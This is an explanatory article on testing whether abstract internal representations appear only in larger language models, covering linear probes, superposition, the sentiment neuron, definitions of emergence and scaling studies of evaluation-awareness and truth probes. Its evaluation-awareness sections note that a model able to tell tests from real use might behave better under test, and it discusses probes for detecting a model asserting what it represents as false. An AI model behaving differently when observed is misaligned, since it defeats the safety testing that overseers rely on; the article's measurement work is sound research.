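# Do abstract representations appear only in larger language models? How to test the claim and what the tests have found

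## What is claimed and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. A training procedure compares the program's predictions with the text that actually follows and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make later predictions a little better. The usual measure of a model's size, or scale, is its number of parameters, which ranges from about a hundred million in small research models to hundreds of billions in the largest. Larger models usually also get more training text and computing power, so it is hard to tell which of the three produced a given improvement.

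Larger language models predict text better, and researchers report that some of their internal representations also become clearer, more general or more widely shared. Examples include a direction that separates true statements from false ones, an internal map of a game board, features that respond to the same meaning in different languages, and plans for words the model has not yet written. These results could mean that growth sharpens structure that small models already have. They could also mean that growth brings a new level of organization, in which, roughly, a few higher-level variables describe and predict the model's behaviour, although nothing so simple would work for a smaller model. Researchers often study the internals of small models because this takes fewer resources, and they hope the lessons will apply to large ones. That hope is reasonable if growth only sharpens existing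 structure, but if it brings new organization, large models could contain structures that researchers could not anticipate from studying small ones.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers. This list passes through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which changes it. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are called activations. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron, and the length of the list is the model's width. Before the first layer, the word "bank" has the same list in "river bank" as in "savings bank". Later layers add information from the earlier words, so the two lists become different, and eventually someone who had only the numbers could tell which sense was meant.

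### A concept as a direction

Imagine a model of width two, so that every activation is a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose that at some layer four phrases give these points:

| Phrase | Activations | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| large house | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| small house | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| large dog | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| small dog | (6, 5) | 7.6 |

Going from large to small adds 3 to the first number and 4 to the second, for both houses and dogs. Scaling that step to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), this model's direction for "small". The score in the last column is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, and a cutoff at 5 sorts the phrases correctly. A medium-sized dog at (4.5, 3) would score 5.1, halfway between the large dog and the small one. Researchers call a concept linearly represented when position along one direction tracks it, as it does here. Both units carry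 part of the concept, so neither unit alone represents "small".

Activations in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can find a direction in them by eye. Researchers instead use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. They hypothesize that concepts behave like directions, and a good deal of evidence suggests that this is approximately true. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) repeats the classic example that the step from "queen" to "king" should be nearly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

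### What makes a representation abstract

These four sentences all express the concept "small": "The box was small." "The box was tiny." "La boîte était petite." "The box fitted inside a matchbox." The second uses a synonym, the third is in French, and the fourth implies the size without naming it. A representation that responds only to the first sentence detects the string "small". One that responds only to the first two also covers a synonym, but only in English. A representation that responds to all four, but not to "the small hours", where "small" does not refer to size, tracks the meaning.

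An abstract representation is one that responds to a shared meaning or role across inputs that differ in wording, topic, format or language. Abstractness in this sense comes in degrees, so a claim about it should say which differences the representation holds across. It doesn't depend on whether the concept itself is intangible, so a model can have an abstract representation of "banana" and a representation of "justice" that is tied to particular words.

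Yang and colleagues quantify this idea by measuring a concept's direction separately in two contexts and taking the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In their example, the direction is the step from circle to square, measured once among red figures and once among blue ones. In the table above, houses and dogs both give the step (3, 4), so the cosine is 1.

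If the small dog moves to (8, 1), the step for dogs becomes (5, 0), and its cosine with the house step falls to 0.6. A probe trained on houses gives this small dog 5.6 and the large dog 2.6, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 3. If the small dog moves to (7, −2) instead, the cosine is 0. Both dogs then score 2.6, and the house probe cannot separate them, though a new probe trained on dogs easily could. The model has information about size in both contexts but no common representation of it.

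The same reasoning gives an error rate. Suppose the scores in the new context scatter around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the step there has length u, and the cosine is α. Then Yang and colleagues show that the probe errs on a share of cases close to

Φ(−αu / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With u = 5 and σ = 1.25, the probe errs about 2% of the time at a cosine of 1, about 12% at 0.6, and half the time at 0. This is the reason for the weight that researchers put on transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset works on a dataset of another kind without retraining. The formula is a little generous, since it places the cutoff midway between the two groups in the new context. A probe that keeps its old cutoff can fail even when its direction is right.

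Their theory is also relevant to model size. In a simplified network they can solve exactly, depth improves the alignment between contexts, and larger language models tend to be deeper. But the geometry of the training data and targets determines the final alignment, so two models of equal size can differ. Alignment can also rise and then fall during training, and in an image network they trained, it levelled off well below 1. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore also means comparing two training histories.

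### Superposition and the advantage of width

A model of width two has room for only two directions at right angles, and a model of width 4,096 has room for 4,096. Language needs far more, since the vocabulary alone often exceeds fifty thousand tokens, not counting concepts such as "small" or "false". *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks by the AI company Anthropic, examined how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction that stands for one interpretable property. This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes interference between the overlapping directions.

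Superposition can represent three concepts in two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a triangle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87), and C at (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Scoring them along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The negative scores are interference, which a network can remove by setting them to zero. If A and B are both present, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and each scores 0.5, so the network still detects both, but at half strength. Superposition is therefore useful when most concepts are absent most of the time, because they then rarely occur together.

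Why width helps is a matter of geometry, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, work it through. When ν directions of length one share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them cannot be smaller than

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

For three directions in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, the same as the overlap in the triangle. When there are many more directions than dimensions, it approaches √(1/m), which is about 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.016 at width 4,096. If fifty other concepts are active at once and their overlaps fall at random on either side of zero, the noise on each reading is about 0.22 in the narrower model and 0.11 in the wider one, against a signal of 1. The wider model also has room for more directions, since at most m(m + 1)/2 can keep this perfectly even spacing, or about 525,000 at width 1,024 and 8.4 million at width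 4,096.

Whether a larger model gains new concepts or only represents the same ones more cleanly depends on how it uses this room, and the toy network in the same paper shows both possibilities. Under weak superposition, the most frequent features get clean directions and the rest get none, so a wider network gains features that the narrower one lacked. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction from the start, and extra width reduces the overlap. Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All showed strong superposition, and the average squared overlap fell smoothly with width m, roughly as 1/m, with no threshold.

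That result favours sharpening, but the measurement is narrow. It covers only the directions that models use for output tokens, and it treats each token as one concept. The direction for "false" plausibly behaves like the direction for the token "table", but the measurement does not test this. A model must also compute a concept before it can store it, and computation takes layers. Liu and colleagues treat the loss from processing in the layers as a separate quantity that they did not study. A shallow model might lack a concept because it has too few layers to compute it, even if its activations have room to store it.

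### The sentiment neuron

The belief that size brings abstraction is older than today's models. An early and often repeated example is a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it at OpenAI on 82 million reviews for about a month. It was a recurrent network, which processes text step by step and updates a list of numbers, in this case 4,096 of them, that summarizes the text so far. The training used no labels for positive and negative reviews.

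Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the final list of numbers to judge the sentiment of other reviews, and found that it relied almost entirely on a single unit. A cutoff on that unit alone sorted a standard set of film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, and the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable to match. The experiment therefore included both a reading of the unit and an intervention, which is a change to an internal representation while the model runs. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), went further than the experiment and stated a belief that the effect is a general property of certain large networks that predict the next step of their input.

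The paper named sufficient capacity as one condition for such features, but it compared smaller networks only on how well they predicted text. The claim that they lacked the unit comes from Ilya Sutskever, one of the three authors, who recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast in May 2020 (episode *Ilya Sutskever*) that a neuron for sentiment appeared when the team went from 500 cells to 4,000. His theory was that a network first uses its capacity on spelling, punctuation and syntax, and models meaning only once it has no syntax left to model. This resembles weak superposition, in which the rarer or less useful features are not represented until there is room for them. The evidence is weak because it is a recollection in conversation, with two sizes and no figures for the smaller one. Two sizes also cannot show whether the unit appears abruptly or gradually.

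Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, trained the same kind of network at NVIDIA with 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 units. Prediction improved with size, and the largest network reached 93.8% on a sentiment benchmark, compared with 91.8% for the original. However, they did not look for the sentiment unit when comparing sizes. Denk's bachelor's thesis, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (2018), varied both network size (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units) and training data (0.2, 2 and 20 million reviews). Sentiment accuracy rose with the number of units. A sentiment unit developed in a network of 2,048 units trained on 20 million reviews, but none developed with 0.2 million. This is only one student project, but it shows that a unit may be missing because of too little training text as easily as because the network is too small.

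Counting neurons can also miss a concept that is spread across many units. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the original network's features and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, was 91.76% with every unit, 91.87% without the neuron, and 88.52% with the neuron alone. They also drew 100 units at random 1,000 times, and most draws gave higher accuracy than the neuron alone. Sentiment was spread across the network, and the neuron was a convenient place to read it. So a network of 500 cells could lack a sentiment neuron and still have a sentiment direction, just as the two-number model above has a direction for "small" but no neuron for it. Sutskever's recollection leaves that possibility open.

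Another test was whether the representation covered more than the latest words. Adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of each sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Much of its apparent judgement of the whole text therefore depended on the last few characters. Averaging the activations over the whole text made the classifier robust to this change but lowered its accuracy on short reviews by a few points.

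### The expectation of confused, then crisp, abstractions

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a broader expectation that developed around image models. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand, since a person can read the coefficients of a linear regression directly. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Still stronger models have crisper concepts. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 was both more capable and more interpretable than AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until about human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

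The dip in the middle became known as the Valley of Confused Abstractions, and a later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, asked whether it exists in language models. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted it, pointing out that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, while the opposite holds for image models. Olah replied that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition based on unsystematic observations of image classifiers. He also listed other possible explanations, including that the weaker image models had overfitted their training data, and thought superposition was the main driver in language models.

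Olah's curve plots how easily a person can understand a model, not how abstract the model's representations are. A model with crisp but alien concepts would be hard to understand, yet its representations could be very abstract. The forum post also contains a testable guess about abstraction, which is that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may be too small to represent "cheese" and "fromage" as the same thing, while a larger model would.

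### The kinds of evidence

Linear probes trained on true and false statements show whether a truth direction transfers from one kind of statement to another, and whether it transfers better in larger models. Researchers studying board games and geography look for an internal map of a situation that the model is given only as text. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, let researchers count abstract features in models of different sizes. Parallel texts in several languages show how much of its internal representation a model shares between them. Other researchers compare how much a model's abstract and concrete concepts improve as models get larger. Interventions test whether a model uses a representation, because information that a probe can extract may play no part in the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical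 Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to decoding a word from the ripples that its block letters leave on a pond. Searching smaller models with equally sensitive methods can show whether they also contain a structure first reported in a large model.

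## Stating a claim that can fail and choosing models to test it

The sentence "this representation emerges with scale" describes a series of models, so a writer should name the models and the quantity measured in each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable, and treats it as a hypothesis to test, not as an explanation. Even with both specified, the sentence can express at least four different claims, and a result that refutes one may support another.

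### Four claims about the smaller models

Suppose researchers find a direction for "false" in a model with 70 billion parameters and report that it emerged with scale. The smaller models in the series might have no such direction, or they might have it with more noise. They might also represent the same information differently, for example with one direction for false statements about cities and an unrelated one for false sums. Or they might have the same direction but not use it when they answer.

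| Claim about the smaller models | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is absent | No search finds it above the level of a control | An equally sensitive search finds it in a smaller model |
| It is present but weaker | The same kind of probe works, with lower scores or poorer transfer | The small model scores at the control level, or as high as the large one |
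| It is present but arranged differently | New probes work in each context, but one probe does not transfer, or the best layer lies elsewhere | Transfer and location match those in the large model |
| It is present but unused | A probe works, but changing the representation hardly changes the output | The same intervention has the same effect at both sizes |

Absence is the hardest result to establish, because a search can fail even when the representation exists. The probe may have had too few training examples, the researchers may have read the wrong layer, or the small model may not know the facts in the test statements. A score at chance may also reflect a small test set. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. On 40 statements, half of them false, a measured AUROC of 0.5 is compatible with a real value of almost 0.7, and on 400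 statements it is compatible with about 0.56. Researchers who claim absence should therefore report the margin of error and show that their method finds some other, equally rare concept in the same small model. A single successful search refutes the claim of absence, provided it beats a control such as a probe on a network with random parameters.

Whether a representation counts as absent or only rearranged can depend on how the researcher defines it. When the small dog in the two-number model moved to (7, −2), the model lost the shared direction for size but kept the information about size. The house probe failed on dogs, but it would also have failed if the model had no information about their size, so researchers also need to train a new probe on dogs.

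A small model may use a representation and still answer poorly because it does not follow the instruction on how to answer. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the representation.

### What a new level of organization demands

A large model could have a direction that a small one lacks just because it has one more feature, without being organized in a new way. The stronger claim, that scale brings a new kind of organization, goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More is different" that new properties appear at each level of complexity. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), in which eight scientists discuss emergence in their fields, gives the standard example that chemistry obeys the laws of physics but nobody can infer chemistry from physics.

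Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, apply this tradition to language models. They start from a complaint about usage. Researchers on language models usually call an ability emergent when small models lack it and a large one suddenly has it. In one of their examples, accuracy on three-digit addition goes from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Krakauer and colleagues object that a surprising score says little about how the network works. (A strict score can also make a smooth gain look like a jump.)

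Their definition requires a reorganization that allows a new and usually shorter description that still predicts the system. Their main example is fluid dynamics. A physicist could follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but total mass, length, pressure and time are enough to predict how the fluid behaves. These variables "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once you know them, the molecular details don't improve the prediction. The definition doesn't require an abrupt change.

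They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a case of emergence. Adding more parts of the same kind may produce an organization with a simpler description. The system may change rapidly, as in a phase transition, into a state that needs a new description. It may build and use compressed internal representations. It may find a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities. Abilities acquired on one task may also be useful for different ones.

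Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a trained network needs stronger evidence of emergence than a crystal does. In physics, large-scale properties arise from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed it to. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous body of text that already contains a great deal of structure. Training might therefore have put the model's abilities there, much as a programmer puts them in a program. A program that works only once its last loop is written also shows a sudden gain in performance, and nobody calls that emergence. In the extreme case, a network could acquire an internal counterpart for every regularity in the text and never need a compact model of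 anything. Scale, unlike temperature, also combines text and parameters, which depend on one another in complicated ways.

They conclude that behaviour alone cannot settle the question, and that researchers must at least identify the higher-level variables inside the network and show that these explain or predict what the model does without reference to individual weights and activations. By this standard, they find the evidence incomplete for all three kinds of claim they review, which are sudden gains, abilities the model was not trained for, and internal models of the world. They consider internal models the most provocative case. Their example is a network that learned a representation of the Othello board from lists of moves, but they note that the experiment did not increase the network's scale and that the causal evidence was weak.

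The criterion of screening off could apply to an internal representation as follows. Let the number T be a statement's score along a model's direction for "false". Suppose that in the large model, T alone predicts 95% of the model's answers about which statements are true, and a predictor with access to every activation gets 96%. T then screens off nearly everything else. Suppose that in the small model, T predicts 70% of the answers and the full activations predict 94%. The small model's answers then depend on many details that T leaves out, such as topic and wording. By this criterion, only the large model has an effective variable for truth, even if a probe finds a direction for "false" in both.

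Krakauer and colleagues leave several parts of such a test undecided. They set no threshold, so it is unclear what to conclude if T predicts 85%. They give no method for finding the right variable, so a failure with T does not rule out some other compact description of the small model. Their conditions also apply to one network at a time, so a small model could meet them, as the Othello network might, and size would then have added nothing new. They acknowledge that no theory yet predicts which tasks a model can master just by growing and which need a change in its internal structure.

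Other definitions of emergence are too easy to satisfy to be useful for comparing models of different sizes. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that starts from physics, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models show genuine emergence because their abilities belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. But this is also true of small networks. The two-number model has a direction for "small" that neither of its units has, so it meets the novelty definition as well as a model with 70 billion parameters does.

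Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a criterion for emergence that researchers can calculate. They count behaviour as emergent only if the parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone, which they call synergy. For example, one fair coin toss gives no information about whether it matches a second, but the two together determine the answer, so the information is entirely synergistic. To apply the criterion to a language model, researchers must decide what counts as a part, which is difficult. Neurons, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and learned features are all candidates. The theory does not specify which to use, and the result may depend on the choice.

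One such measure, Ψ, is the information a representation carries about its own next state minus the sum of what each unit carries about that state separately. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) followed Ψ while they trained a small network, with 500 fixed units feeding a trained layer of ten, to predict chaotic systems. Ψ fell for about ten passes through the data and then rose for the rest of training, but it did not recover when they scrambled the targets. Such measures can therefore track learning, but they are awkward for comparing models of different sizes. Ψ stayed negative throughout because the subtraction counts shared information once for every unit that carries it, and a larger network has more units to subtract. Comparing raw values would therefore tend to give the larger model a lower score, whatever its organization.

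### Choosing the models

Ideally, the models would differ only in size. Models from the same family come closest, since they usually share an architecture, training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Pythia models of every size were even trained on the same text in the same order. In most other families, larger models also get more computing power and sometimes more training text, and the amount of text mattered on its own in Denk's sentiment networks.

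Comparing models across families introduces further differences. If one tokenizer keeps a word whole and another splits it in three, a probe that reads the last token reads different things in the two models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, can also differ widely. On the same 100 questions, it was 78 for Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters and 26 for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), which reports these measurements, attributes the gap to architecture and tokenizer and compares perplexities only within a model.

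Manek studies evaluation awareness, the internal signals that separate test prompts from real use. It matters for safety because a model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests than elsewhere. Results also depend on whether researchers use base or chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat or instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Comparing a 1-billion-parameter base model with a 10-billion-parameter chat model would therefore show a gain of about 0.12 to 0.24, of which only about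 0.07 would come from size.

Tuning can also change the representation itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extracted a direction for evaluation at each training stage of the Olmo 3 models. All the tuned stages gave nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.998. The cosine between the base model and the tuned ones was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. If a study switches from base to chat models partway up the size range, this rotation could look like an effect of size.

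Comparing models also requires a rule for matching their layers. Layer 10 is near the middle of a model with 24 layers and near the start of one with 64, so researchers usually divide the layer number by the total to get a relative depth. Many then report the score at the best layer. This slightly favours large models, because they have more layers and so more chances of a high score. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another helps reduce this bias.

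The position of the best layer can also be unstable. Nayan and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. Of about 40 layers, the best was layer 6 with reasoning and layer 33 without, although the peak AUROC hardly differed (0.696 and 0.684). When several layers score about equally, a small disturbance can change which one ranks first, so the whole curve across layers is more informative than its peak.

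Most of these precautions are impossible with closed models. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, and outsiders cannot read the activations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognize test transcripts, places closed models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in order of release within each family. A later release may be larger, or it may be a smaller model trained on better data, so a rise in scores along that order is not clear evidence of an effect of size.

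### How often chance produces a trend

If size has no effect on a measure and the scores differ only because of noise, every ordering of the models is equally likely. With two models, the larger one scores higher with probability 1/2. Three models have six possible orderings, and the score rises with size at every step in only one of them, so the probability is 1/6. It falls to 1/24 with four models, 1/120 with five and 1/720 with six. The best-known results on truth directions come from three sizes of Llama, so their ordering alone would arise by chance one time in six.

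These probabilities apply to one measure fixed in advance. If a researcher follows ten unrelated concepts across three sizes, the probability that at least one rises at every step by chance is 84%, and with four sizes it is still 35%. Trying several layers, prompts or probes and reporting the clearest result also makes a false positive more likely. A second model family is a good safeguard, because the probability that the same measure rises at every step by chance in two families of three sizes each is 1/36, provided their errors are independent.

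Noise can also interrupt a real trend. For a test of 400 prompts, half of each kind, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.035. If the real gain is 0.07 per tenfold increase in model size, as Nayan and colleagues found for behaviour, a model twice as large gains only 0.02. Noise would then put the two models in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. A single dip therefore does not refute a trend, and dips are likely when a study tests closely spaced sizes. The ordering also ignores the size of the differences, so it can supplement a fitted slope and its margin of error but cannot replace them.

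### Evaluation awareness: a power law and its critics

In 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, meaning that multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the measure by a fixed factor. Their study covered 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and they concluded that researchers could use the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models. In June 2026, Manek published a study of 11 models from three families and found no such law.

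The two studies used nearly the same method. Both started from 203 contrasting prompts written for earlier work, such as a question asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with yes and no as answers. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for one kind of prompt from the average for the other to get a direction. They then scored each of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of test-like and ordinary requests, by its average position along that direction. Both reported the result from the best layer.

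The table below gives Manek's results. The last column shows the share of correct answers when Manek simply asked the model whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of the peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
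| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In Qwen 2.5, the larger model has the higher AUROC in 7 of the 15 possible pairs, about what chance would give. In Gemma 2, AUROC falls at both steps up in model size. This would happen by chance with probability 1/6, but the drops, 0.096 and 0.074, are two to three times the standard error of a difference.

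Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of families. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS in their main analysis, while Manek used Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Their measurements agree on Qwen 2.5, the only family both examined. Like Manek, Chaudhary and colleagues found no rise with size, peaks in late layers, and a best layer of 2 in the 32-billion-parameter model. They put these results in an appendix and left Qwen out of the main analysis, citing its unusual pattern and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. This removed the family with the most sizes and the clearest exception to the law.

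Manek tested whether Qwen had memorized these prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the 11 models reproduced much of the rest, and Qwen did no better than the others. Every model also predicted the test questions less well than comparable questions from the same dataset, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Manek notes that models may still have seen general discussion of AI evaluation in training. But these results give little support for setting Qwen aside on this benchmark because of memorization.

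Even without Qwen, the evidence for a law within families is thin. The 2025 paper lists ten models outside Qwen: five from Gemma 3, two each from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one from GPT-OSS. If size had no effect, the paper's measure would still rise with size in both Llama and Phi-3 one time in four, and a single GPT-OSS model cannot show a trend. The largest Gemma 3 model departed from its family's pattern. The paper also gives no exponent, so nobody can make the forecast. Its measure, the distance of AUROC from 0.5, cannot exceed 0.5, so a power law would have to fail at some size anyway.

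That measure differs from Manek's in how it treats layers that score below chance. If a layer ranks the prompts almost backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, its distance from 0.5 is 0.3, the same as for a layer that scores 0.8. Manek's peak would not reflect such a layer. The difference could matter in practice, because Heidari and colleagues found several layers below chance in Olmo models. A direction that points the wrong way on new prompts does carry information, but it is odd evidence that the model represents "this is a test" in a general way. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that size was not the only influence, since changing the template that formats a conversation substantially lowered the peak for GPT-OSS. They warn that many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so even published parameter counts may not be comparable.

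Nayan and colleagues later applied the same kind of probe to base and chat versions of Gemma 3, at three of the sizes that Chaudhary and colleagues had used. They tested it on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and on a second set in which test prompts and real requests both appear in benchmark format and in casual format. Peak AUROC was:

| Gemma 3 size (billions) | Base, original prompts | Chat, original prompts | Base, formats balanced | Chat, formats balanced |
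|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.680 | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.673 |
| 12 | 0.696 | 0.810 | 0.665 | 0.728 |

On the original prompts, the measured value rises with each increase in model size for the chat models, as the power law predicts, but not for the base models. The 2025 study used only instruction-tuned models. When the prompt formats are balanced, the rise disappears in the chat models too. So the trend in this family depends on both the model version and the prompts, though three sizes are too few to say much about either effect.

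The balanced set comes from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). Test prompts usually look like benchmarks, with multiple-choice options and fixed templates, while real requests usually look casual, so a probe may learn to detect format instead of purpose. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and then rewrote real requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. After training on all four combinations of format and purpose, it misclassified only 7.2%. The retrained probe may have learned to recognize the four sources of its training prompts, because the prompts used to evaluate it came from the same sources. Still, the first result shows that a higher AUROC in a larger model could mean that the probe is better at detecting multiple-choice questions.

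*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes that this dependence on format decreases as models get larger. Among the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 models it studied, the smaller ones relied on format and the larger ones often used higher-order reasoning. That would be both a difference in arrangement and a gain in abstraction. Nayan and colleagues found contrary evidence when they asked models directly. On the balanced prompts, the best detector was a chat model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 0.622, while two strong detectors with 8 and 9 billion parameters fell to about 0.5.

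The claim that abstract representations are absent looks wrong for open models with half a billion parameters or more. Heidari and colleagues found a best-layer AUROC above 0.7 in all six of their models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, while a random direction did not give this separation. Nayan and colleagues reached 0.753 in a base Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters. It is unclear whether the small models use the signal. Manek's two Qwen models with the highest AUROC answered at or slightly below chance when asked, but that study included no intervention. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which has the highest AUROC in the table, gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so its poor accuracy may reflect trouble following instructions.

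Manek found that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 the best layer moves from the end of the network towards the beginning as models get larger. Manek tentatively suggests that small models detect tests through surface cues that become separable only after much processing, while larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and earlier. Nayan and colleagues only partly replicated Manek's results. They found nearly the same AUROC for both Llama 3.2 chat models, but for Gemma 2 the score rose from 2 to 9 billion parameters in both base and chat versions. At 9 billion, they found the best layer near the start, at layer 4, while Manek had found it near the end.

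The early peaks also fit a less abstract explanation. A relative depth of 0.021 in Qwen's 48-layer model is the first layer, where activations have taken in little context. The score averages over all the words in a prompt, so a signal that is strongest in the first layer probably reflects which words the prompt contains. Testing the probe on evaluation prompts and real requests that use the same vocabulary would show whether it detects anything more abstract.

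## Testing for a truth direction in models of different sizes

The best-known claim that a representation becomes more abstract as models get larger is about truth. If large models had a direction that separated true statements from false ones regardless of subject or wording, researchers could use it to check whether a model treats a statement as false even while asserting it. But a truth probe, like a probe for evaluation awareness, can instead detect a feature of the wording that happens to match the label.

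### Training a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements with known labels, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for one token, usually the full stop at the end, because the activations there can draw on the whole sentence. They set some statements aside for testing and fit the probe to the rest, without changing the model.

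The most common probe is logistic regression. It gives each statement a score z and turns it into a probability that the statement is true:

z = w · (h − μ)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the statement's activations, μ is the average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each position in h. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the w that minimizes

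(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yz)) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where N is the number of statements and y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A statement with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum if it is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes cost the most. The last term penalizes long weight vectors, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training set. The direction of w is then the candidate truth direction.

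Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also used a probe that needs no optimization. Like the studies of evaluation awareness, they subtracted one average from another, here that of the false statements (μ⁻) from that of the true ones (μ⁺):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · h)), with h centred as before. They call this a mass-mean probe. The two methods can give different directions, as in this made-up model of width two, where truth adds (2, 0) to the activations and a statement's being about a capital city adds (2, 2).

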